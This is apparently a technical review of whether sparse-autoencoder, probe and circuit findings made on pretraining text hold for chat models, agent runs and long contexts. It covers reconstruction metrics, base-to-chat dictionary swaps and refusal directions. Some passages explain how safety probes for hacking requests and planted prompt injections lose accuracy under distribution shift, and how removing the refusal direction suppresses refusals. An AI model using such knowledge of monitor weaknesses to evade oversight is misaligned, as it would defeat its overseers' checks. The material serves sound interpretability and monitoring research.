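# Whether interpretability findings on pretraining text transfer to chat, agentic and long-context deployment

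## Where interpretability findings are made and where models are used

Interpretability research explains a language model's outputs by what the model computes internally. Researchers usually build and check these explanations on ordinary written text, such as web pages and books, or on short sentences made from a template. People mostly use the models in other ways, such as holding conversations with them, letting them operate email accounts and web browsers, and pasting in whole code repositories. Whether an explanation from the first setting still holds in the second has to be tested, and the answer already matters to companies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that check the internal state of Gemini, Google's main language model, for hacking requests. Its findings informed monitors that Google now runs in public versions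 of Gemini.

### Tokens, activations and two kinds of model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers with several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The activation depends on the token and everything before it, so the same word has different activations after a news story and after a user's question.

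A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its pretraining text, which is mostly web pages, books and code. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a chat model answers "Paris".

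The second stage also fixes a format, the chat template, which wraps each message in control tokens that mark whose turn it is. The glossary of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) lists markers for the start and end of a turn and for the user and model roles. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that model families mark the same roles (system, user, tool) with entirely different token sequences. Pretraining text is neither a rollout, which is text that a model generates in answer to a prompt, nor on-policy data, which is data that the model under study wrote itself.

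### Dictionaries, probes and circuits

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, define it in two steps. An encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into $M$ strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

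$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to exactly zero. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Training minimises the average of this loss over activations from a body of text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), writes this average explicitly as an expectation. Representing a direction that is common in the text lowers the average a good deal. Representing one that appears only in, say, a chat model's refusals lowers it very little if the text contains few refusals, so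 the dictionary may never include a latent for it. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the passages on which it is strongest, so the labels also depend on the choice of text.

A probe is a small classifier for one labelled property. The linear version used by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, computes

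$$z = w^{\top} h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

from an activation $h$, and reads $p$ as the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels $y$ (1 or 0) to minimise the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$. Dong and colleagues take $h$ at a single position, where the assistant's turn opens. One of the baseline probes of Kramár and colleagues averages over the whole input instead, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^{\top}x_j$, so the number of tokens $n$ enters the score directly.

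Circuits are claims about components. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treat the model as a graph $G$ whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges carry signals between them. A circuit $C$ is a small subgraph said to carry out a task. To test it, researchers switch off everything outside $C$ and check how much of the behaviour survives:

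$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit's components switched off as well. If the full model prefers the right answer by 4.0, the switched-off model by 0.5 and the circuit by 3.3, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. In a standard task, the model must supply "Mary" to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands something to someone. Rai and colleagues point out that such a task is defined only by the list of prompts used to represent it.

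"Transfer" can therefore refer to several claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between recovering a known structure, describing a feature correctly, identifying computations the model actually uses, and being useful for some purpose. One of these can hold on a different kind of text when another fails. For example, a probe may still detect attacks in a new application even though it responds to a cue that merely accompanies them.

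### Every score belongs to a body of text

Faithfulness, in the broad sense of how closely an explanation reproduces what the model computes, is an average. If $s(E, x)$ is the score of explanation $E$ on input $x$, and $D$ is the reference distribution (the body of inputs chosen for fitting or scoring), then

$$F_D(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(E, x)\,]$$

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses this formula for circuits, averaging over the prompts of a task. Changing $D$ can change the score even when the model and the explanation stay the same. Suppose an explanation scores 0.95 on prose and 0.50 on the output of software tools. Its average is 0.94 on a test set that is 98% prose and 2% tool output, but 0.68 in a product whose input is 40% prose and 60% tool output.

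Real gaps can be larger than this. Rai and colleagues looked for the circuit a chat model uses to recall which object is in which box. The circuit they found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has planted in text a tool returns. The median score was 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5, on the usual test, which takes its harmless examples from other points in attacked conversations. The median was 0.87 when each harmless example was the same moment of the same task without the attack.

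An average over $D$ can also hide wide variation between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines circuits that are faithful on average but very unfaithful on some individual prompts. In one case, a measure of unfaithfulness fell to 0.267 when the circuit had 31 connections, then rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. The paper attributes most such extremes to how the measure behaves at a single point and only a few to missing components, so a very poor score on one deployed conversation is weak evidence by itself that the circuit is incomplete.

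### The metrics

Loss recovered is a metric for dictionaries. Researchers replace the activations at some layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and compare the model's prediction loss with its loss when the activations are deleted. If the loss is normally 2.0 per token, 10.0 after deletion and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0), or 95%. That figure overstates how well the dictionary works, because the remaining increase of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than it does with the original activations. McDougall and colleagues report the increase itself, which they call delta loss.

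Explained variance compares reconstruction error with the spread of the activations. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean and the average squared error is 10, the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. The spread also depends on the text. On a narrower set of inputs with a spread of 25, the dictionary explains only 60%, even though the error is still 10.

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a detector gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

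A working monitor also needs a threshold, and it makes two kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector misses one of two harmful requests (a false negative rate of 50%) and flags one of three harmless requests (a false positive rate of 33%). AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so if every score shifts upward on a new kind of input, AUROC stays the same while the false positive rate may rise sharply. Even a 1% false positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

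### Reference text and deployed inputs

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. The OpenAI researchers fitted a dictionary of 2.1 million latents to the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining documents, with a context of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages. They chose that text because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form in pretraining. They then applied the dictionary to chat models answering users' questions, before and after training on bad advice.

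McDougall and colleagues scored their dictionaries, unless they note otherwise, on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the pretraining distribution, about 2.1 million tokens. They excluded padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens from the results. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they continued training the dictionaries on rollouts, with prompts from two public collections of user conversations. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, instead trained every dictionary in its release on in-house pretraining data, including the set for a chat model. It filtered out activations of extreme size, which in two of the models occurred mostly on the first token of a sequence.

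How the text is prepared also matters. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A block can begin mid-sentence, and its later tokens can draw on an unrelated document earlier in the block. Li and colleagues instead feed in whole conversations, one at a time, with the chat template in place. Even these are short, with 96.6% having at most 2,048 tokens. Circuit studies use still smaller inputs, often a sentence or two. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it.

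Deployed inputs differ from pretraining text. A conversation opens with control tokens, alternates between speakers, and contains much text that the model wrote itself. An agent run, as Kale and Vishwanath describe it, starts with a user's request and continues through several tool calls, each of which brings in emails, files or web pages that other people wrote. Their runs come from AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack messaging and travel booking. Dong and colleagues use the same environment and allow runs of up to 32,000 tokens, with no limit on the number of turns.

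The contrast is greatest for long documents. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on coding requests padded with whole software repositories, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. That is nearly 900 times the context window Wang and colleagues used to fit their dictionary.

### Weights, topics, format and length

Moving from reference text to deployment can change four things at once, and most uses of the word "transfer" lump them together.

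When an explanation made on a base model is applied to the chat model derived from it, the weights change, and they can change while the text stays the same. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model, using the same dictionary for both. The dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.86 in the base model and 0.89 in the chat model.

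*Topics*, including language and style, can change while the model stays the same. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's earlier collection, scored its dictionaries on separate parts of a public text corpus. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

*Format* covers control tokens, turns and tool output. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests something close to this by changing either the context or wrapper around a passage or the passage's own punctuation and wording, then recording which latents respond. Across 27 dictionaries, changes to the context or wrapper had the larger average effect for all 1,000 prompts. A latent's label based on bare web text may therefore describe its behaviour inside a chat template poorly, although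 a different set of active latents is not necessarily an error, since the model's own activations also change. Control tokens pose a further difficulty because some have far larger activations than other tokens. The Gemma Scope team left out the tokens that open the user's turn for this reason when it trained dictionaries for a chat model.

The fourth change is *length*. *Gemma Scope* also plots reconstruction error against position, up to token 1,024. The error rises steeply over the first few tokens, then slowly levels off for the main activation stream.

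| Comparison | Weights | Topics | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues: same web text, base and chat model | changed | same | same | same |
| *Gemma Scope*: parts of a text corpus | same | changed | mostly same | same |
| *Gemma Scope*: base-model dictionaries on chat rollouts | changed | changed | changed | not matched |
| Rai and colleagues: variants of one task | same | changed | same | nearly same |
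| Kale and Vishwanath: probes in new applications | same | changed | mostly same | not matched |
| Kramár and colleagues: short training prompts, very long test prompts | same | partly changed | mostly same | changed |

Tests on chat models of dictionaries trained on web text mostly belong in the third row and change several things at once. Circuit studies tend to vary either the wording of prompts or, through fine-tuning, the model's weights. Work on probes for harmful requests usually keeps the model fixed and varies the topic or the style of attack. Agent transcripts bring new topics, new formats and greater length all at once. A monitor on live traffic is exposed to all of these changes, and to new weights whenever the company updates the model.

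The changes sometimes can't be separated in practice. Dong and colleagues replayed the same agent runs through base versions of two chat models to test whether base models already represent planted instructions. Because base models have had no training on a chat template, the team replaced the control tokens with a plain-text dialogue, so the weights and the format changed together. If a score falls in such a comparison, either change or both could be the cause. A steady score is easier to interpret, though two opposite effects can still cancel.

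## Reconstruction tests of web-text dictionaries on chat models

The simplest way to test transfer is to move a dictionary from one model to another and see how well it still works. In 2024 four researchers did this with three small open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, and the chat model derived from each. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, both at a middle layer. All the training text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code.

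The team then swapped the dictionaries and scored them on 50,000 to 100,000 further tokens of the Pile, with no chat template. Only the weights changed, so this comparison isolates their effect better than most later ones do.

| Model under test | Dictionary trained on | Active latents per token | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, chat | chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
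| Mistral-7B, chat | base model | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B, base | base model | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B, base | chat model | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | base model | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat | chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat | base model | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

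The team concluded that dictionaries usually transfer between base and chat models, with Gemma as the exception. Measured by loss recovered, the base model's dictionary works almost as well on Mistral's chat model as the chat model's own dictionary. Transfer looks weaker when measured by explained variance.

### How loss recovered hides damage

For the base dictionary in Mistral's chat model, the normal loss is 1.70 per token, the loss with the reconstruction is 1.80, and the loss with the activations deleted is 10.37. So the dictionary recovers

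$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%$$

The score is high largely because the loss with the activations deleted is 10.37. That is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the size of Mistral's vocabulary, so the model without those activations does no better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A dictionary could raise the loss by 0.87, more than eight times as much as this one, and still recover 90%. The team acknowledged that deleting the activations is a very unrealistic baseline.

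Reconstruction degrades more on the other measures. With the base dictionary, reconstructing the chat model's activations takes about 25% more active latents, and the squared error is still 26% higher. Unexplained variance rises from 30.8% to 39.1%. Transfer is worse in the opposite direction, where using the chat dictionary on the base model raises the loss increase from 0.12 to 0.28.

For Qwen, the two metrics rank the dictionaries differently. The base dictionary raises the chat model's loss by 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the chat model's own dictionary, but its squared error is 74% higher. The model can therefore predict the next token on web text well even from a noticeably less accurate reconstruction of its activations.

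### Outlier activations and the Gemma failure

All the scores in the table exclude the few tokens with extremely large activations. The team set a threshold on the length of the activation vector for each model and dropped every token above it, which removed between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens. In Mistral's chat model, 53% of these outliers were the beginning-of-sequence token and 46% were newlines. In Qwen's chat model, all of them were either the beginning-of-sequence token or tokens in the first ten positions.

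Dictionaries reconstruct the other model's outliers very badly. Putting the outlier tokens back raised the base dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral's chat model from 1,327 to about 724,000 and lowered explained variance to 32.2%. Loss recovered barely changed, falling from 98.85% to 98.38%. The effect on Qwen was stronger. Loss recovered was 93.08%, and explained variance was −160%, which means the reconstruction was worse than replacing every activation with the mean.

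Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens that are outliers seems harmless on web text but is less clearly so in chat, because the outliers are mostly structural tokens and a chat template consists of structural tokens. The filter may remove the positions needed to study what a model computes at the start of the assistant's turn.

The failure on Gemma v1 2B has a different cause, since it persists with the outliers removed. The base dictionary raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The chat dictionary activated 6,928 of its 32,768 latents on a typical token of the base model, so its output was no longer usefully sparse. The team traced this to the weights, which differ far more than is usual between a base model and its chat version. The web-text comparison in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* found almost no difference between base and chat for the second-generation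 model of the same size, so the problem does not seem to affect the Gemma family as a whole.

A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, looked for a way to predict such failures without much computation. Before testing any dictionary, it compared the activations of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems and Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code with those of their base models. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The dictionaries also transferred better to the fine-tuned Mistral model. For Mistral, the loss increase was 0.15 in the base model and 0.16 in the fine-tuned one, while explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58. For Gemma, the loss increase went from 0.51 to 4.21, and explained variance from 0.97 to −10.27.

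The project also correlated each latent's activations in the base and fine-tuned models. The mean correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, although about a tenth of the Gemma latents still exceeded 0.8. Some latents may therefore transfer even when the dictionary as a whole fails. Two model pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the fine-tuned Gemma had gone through chat training before its Python training, so it was two steps away from its base model. The project also filtered outliers, and it scored both dictionaries only on their original training text, not on mathematics or code.

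### The same dictionaries on instructions and answers

The 2024 team also ran a small test on chat text. Mistral's chat model answered about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, always choosing the most likely token. The team then inserted each dictionary at either the prompt positions or the answer positions, again excluding outliers.

| Text, Mistral-7B chat model | Dictionary | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
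|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | chat model | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| The Pile | base model | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Rollouts | chat model | 0.30 | 97.67% | 54.4% |
| Rollouts | base model | 0.33 | 97.42% | 49.7% |
| User prompts | chat model | −0.08 | 100.9% | 62.6% |
| User prompts | base model | 0.00 | 99.95% | 52.3% |

Both dictionaries reconstructed activations less well on the rollouts than on the Pile. The chat model's own dictionary explained 14.8 points less variance on rollouts. On the Pile, replacing it with the base model's dictionary lowered explained variance by only 8.3 points. For this model, the kind of text therefore mattered more than which model's activations the dictionary was trained on.

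The loss recovered on rollouts, 97.42% with the base dictionary, also understates the damage. The model's loss on text it has just written is only 0.16, which corresponds to a typical probability of 85% per token. The base dictionary raises the loss to 0.49, which corresponds to 61%.

Loss on user prompts is a poor measure of whether the chat model's computation is intact, because chat training does not teach a model to predict what users write. When the reconstruction from the chat model's own dictionary replaces the real activations, the loss goes down, so the dictionary appears to improve the model. Explained variance is more informative on these prompts, and it differs by about ten points between the two dictionaries.

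### A cheap repair

To deal with the outliers, the team trained Mistral's base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. With outliers included in the scoring, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of the dictionary trained from scratch, and the number of active latents fell from 170 to 86. A similar repair for Qwen took 2.5 million tokens and raised explained variance from −160% to 74.2%. The team did not try to repair the Gemma dictionary.

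The repair adapts the dictionary to new weights, but because the 5 million tokens again came from the Pile, it provides no evidence about conversations. The team also did not check whether the repaired dictionary's latents were as easy to interpret as those of a dictionary trained from scratch.

Two papers suggest that this second gap matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 97.2%, 97.6% and 97.7% of the loss. Because ten times as much data raised the score by only 0.5 percentage points, a good score after 5 million tokens is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the same latents as a much longer run would. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed the directions of the latents at random values, trained only the rest of the dictionary, and found that the model's prediction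 loss was about the same as with fully trained dictionaries. However, explained variance was 0.43 or less with random directions, compared with 0.81 with learned ones.

### Other layers and other models

The earlier 2024 study tested only middle layers. *Llama Scope* (2024) introduced dictionaries for every layer of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the chat version with 4,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The dictionaries worked about as well as they had on the base model at every layer except the last.

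At a middle layer, one of these dictionaries raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat model. The two increases are not directly comparable because the text changed along with the model. *Llama Scope* warns against reading the smaller increase as evidence that the dictionary works better on the chat model, since predicting the chat data may be less sensitive to errors in the activations.

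*DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same exception in a different kind of model. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a row of masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries from its base and chat versions performed almost identically in the chat model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, both on ordinary text and on short rollouts. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the chat dictionary did. This may be because the last layers prepare the output, which chat training changes most.

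Most of the ready-made dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* come from base models, so anyone using them on a chat model needs to know how well they transfer. The collection includes dictionaries for the final layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the last-layer dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B to the model's chat version. On 549 questions that the model had refused or answered wrongly, explained variance was 0.50. An earlier check had given 0.82 but had mistakenly used activations from four layers before the intended one, which shows that a dictionary can score better on the wrong layer than on the right one. The paper calls the transfer marginal and relies instead on an intervention on the latents it had selected, which flipped the outcome in all 30 cases.

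### Training dictionaries on conversations

If the training text matters as much as the Alpaca test suggests, the obvious remedy is to train dictionaries on conversations. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of training data for dictionaries on seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families: blocks of the Pile, conversations joined and cut into blocks, and whole conversations. They trained each dictionary on about 41 million tokens and tested it on 5,000 other conversations.

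The abstract reports an error of 0.6468 for whole conversations against 5.1985 for the baseline. Both figures are base-2 logarithms of the squared error on control tokens only, for one dictionary in Qwen2.5-7B. The squared error itself was about 36.7 with Pile blocks, 2.8 with conversation blocks and 1.6 with whole conversations. Switching from web text to conversations therefore reduced the error thirteenfold, and keeping the conversations whole reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

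Over all tokens, the results are more mixed. For one dictionary in Llama-3.2-3B, whole conversations gave 16% less error than Pile blocks and about 2% less than conversation blocks. For another, at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, switching from Pile blocks to conversation blocks cut the error almost sevenfold. Most of the benefit in these examples comes from using chat data rather than from keeping conversations whole. Keeping them whole helps most on control tokens, where it cut the error about sixfold in a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with both methods limited to 2,048 tokens of context.

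Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how consistent the top five passages for each latent were. The two highest ratings require a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of latents got one of these ratings when the dictionary was trained on whole conversations, compared with 10.2% for conversation blocks and 7.0% for Pile blocks. All three dictionaries had little training by current standards, so the gap might narrow with more data.

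For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started from the base model's dictionary and trained it further on chat rollouts, with prompts from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They cite the 2024 swap results as the reason for starting there, and report that training converges faster. This start also keeps most latents matched between the two dictionaries, so researchers can compare the base and chat models latent by latent. The method addresses both the change in weights and the change in text. Its benefit on real conversations is harder to judge, because the paper's standard scores come from pretraining text with the special tokens left out.

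*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains its dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3 on web text and evaluates them on a held-out billion tokens of the same kind of text.

### Massive activations and inflated scores

The outliers that spoiled the swap tests can also make a dictionary look much better than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the unusually large values that many models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values draw attention towards tokens such as the first one, often regardless of the text's content. They are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations, between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers of the ten models tested.

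Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along this main direction, and let $U$ stand for the unexplained fraction of the variance in question. Then

$$U_{total} = w_1 U_{main} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{rest}$$

A dictionary trained on such activations learns the main direction almost perfectly, so $U_{main}$ is close to zero and

$$U_{rest} \approx \frac{U_{total}}{1 - w_1}$$

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97 and the dictionary leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained. Dividing that 0.4% by $1 - w_1 = 0.03$ gives about 13% of the variance outside the main direction left unexplained. The extreme case is Qwen-2.5-7B, where a dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction. The approximation matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%.

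Explained variance collapsed in the swap tests, where the dictionaries had not learned the other model's outliers, and was close to 100% here, where they had. In both cases, a handful of tokens with little content determined the score.

The same tokens also affect which latents rank as most important, which researchers often measure by how much the loss rises when they switch a latent off. Across five strongly affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents failed to reappear when Delisle and Tan retrained the dictionary from a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Different runs had built the main direction from different latents, and removing any one of these raised the loss a lot. An explanation based on the top-ranked latents could therefore change between two training runs of the dictionary, even with the same model and text.

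The paper's remedy is to subtract the main direction from the activation, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the direction back before the activation returns to the model. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then reappeared. The error outside the main direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others.

Released dictionaries differ in how much the main direction lowers their reported unexplained share. The median unexplained share outside that direction was 2.1 times the reported one for Gemma Scope 2 and at most 1.05 times for Llama Scope. For Qwen-Scope it was 98.8 times, but this drops to about 1.03 once extreme activations are removed, as its developers did in training. Dropping only the first token is not always enough. It reduced the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

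Delisle and Tan used short Wikipedia passages, so the size of the effect on chat-formatted text is unknown. Even so, a base-to-chat comparison that reports explained variance near 100% without mentioning outliers is suspect.

### What an average over tokens can show

Averages can show whether a dictionary fails wholesale. They were enough to show that the Gemma v1 dictionary was useless in the chat model, without inspecting individual latents. Mean squared error also limits how common large errors can be. Because squared error is never negative, at most 1% of tokens can have a squared error more than 100 times the mean. The mean loss increase gives no such bound, because loss falls on some tokens and this can cancel large increases on others.

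The average increase in loss can be small even when the dictionary fails at an important token. Suppose that whether a chat model refuses a request is determined at one token in a 500-token conversation, and that the dictionary raises the loss by 5 at that token and nowhere else. The average would rise by 0.01, a tenth of the increase that the base dictionary caused in Mistral's chat model on web text, but a monitor that looks for refusals would be reading the token where the dictionary fails.

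A small reconstruction error can still remove something important if it lies along the direction that carries a particular concept. Google found a hint of this in 2024 with Gemma 2 9B. On 1,024 rollouts, dictionaries trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself, but the gap in explained variance was wider. Google's researchers guessed that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds a few new ones with little influence on the next token. Losing those new features would lower explained variance while barely changing the loss, but neither measure would show which features were missing. Testing whether a particular concept is missing requires knowing its direction in the chat model, which researchers know for only a few concepts, including refusal.

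## Whether web-text dictionaries contain the concepts that matter in chat

Refusal is a good test case because researchers can measure its direction without a dictionary. They run a chat model on harmful and harmless instructions, average each group's activations at the last token before the reply, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding this direction to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it suppresses refusals. A dictionary that describes the chat model well should be able to express this direction with a few latents.

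### Two dictionaries for one small chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who also ran the 2024 swap tests, tried this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two dictionaries for the model's middle layer, one on the Pile and the other on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They put both kinds of text in Qwen's chat template, presenting each Pile document as a user's message, so the model's weights and the control tokens were the same and the main difference was the content of the text.

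| Dictionary trained on | Scored on | Active latents per token | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS chats | LMSYS chats | 57 | 0.390 | 96.18% | 81.16% |
| The Pile | LMSYS chats | 75 | 0.502 | 95.07% | 75.42% |
| LMSYS chats | The Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.66% | 74.15% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.11% | 80.81% |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text. On chats, the Pile dictionary explained about six points less variance and needed 18 more latents per token, so by these scores it is somewhat worse but still usable. The scores come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each.

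The gap was much larger for refusal. Because a dictionary's decoder is linear, its version of the refusal direction is a weighted sum of latent directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i c_i\, d_i, \qquad c_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on one group of instructions. The team ranked the latents by the size of $c_i$, kept the top $k$, and refitted their weights to best approximate the true direction. More than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary were needed to approximate it better than a single latent from the LMSYS dictionary. The Pile dictionary therefore holds some information about refusal, but a researcher would have to interpret dozens of latents to recover it.

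The individual latents also differ. In the LMSYS dictionary, the two latents with the largest weights were active on the control tokens that follow a harmful request, and the third was active on those that follow a harmless one. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent was active on control tokens, but often at the end of an assistant's reply, and the second was active on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction responded mainly to harmful words such as "bomb", wherever they appeared in the request. Intervening on its LMSYS counterpart changed the model's refusals more than intervening on the Pile latent did.

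Kissane and colleagues then trained two more dictionaries on the same texts, using the base model's activations. The base-model dictionary trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. For this concept, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. Even a dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the replies, did better than the Pile dictionary.

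This result comes from one very small model with one dictionary of each kind, so the exact count of 32 might change in another training run, but a difference this large is less likely to disappear.

The refusal direction is also narrower than its name suggests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in two chat models. In one comparison, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety refusals and for requests that lack necessary information had a similarity of 0.13. The team found a few latents common to many kinds of refusal and many more that were specialised. A dictionary could reproduce the direction for harmful requests well and still lack some of those specialised latents.

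### Why rare concepts go missing

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile dictionary lacks a clean refusal latent because the web contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions. Training minimises the average loss over the text, so giving a concept its own latent reduces the loss in proportion to how often the concept appears. If a concept appears on one token in a thousand in chats and one in a million on the web, the reduction is a thousand times smaller on web text. With only 32,768 latents, training will probably use them for more common concepts. The Pile dictionary does have a general "harm" latent, which fits this account.

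In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cite an earlier estimate that a dictionary may need a billion latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The estimate doesn't settle whether the concept's frequency matters in the dictionary's training text or in the language model's, because concepts that are common in one are usually common in the other. Their experiment helps separate the two. They started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a Gemma model, which had been trained on the web corpus OpenWebText. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from OpenWebText, then continued training one copy of the dictionary on those tokens and another, for comparison, on the full corpus.

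On physics papers, the specialised dictionary damaged the model's predictions less at the same number of active latents. It also covered a higher share of rare physics terms. A term counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most strongly. Both dictionaries had the same number of latents and were trained on the same model with text from the same corpus, so changing how often physics appeared was enough to change which concepts the dictionary contained.

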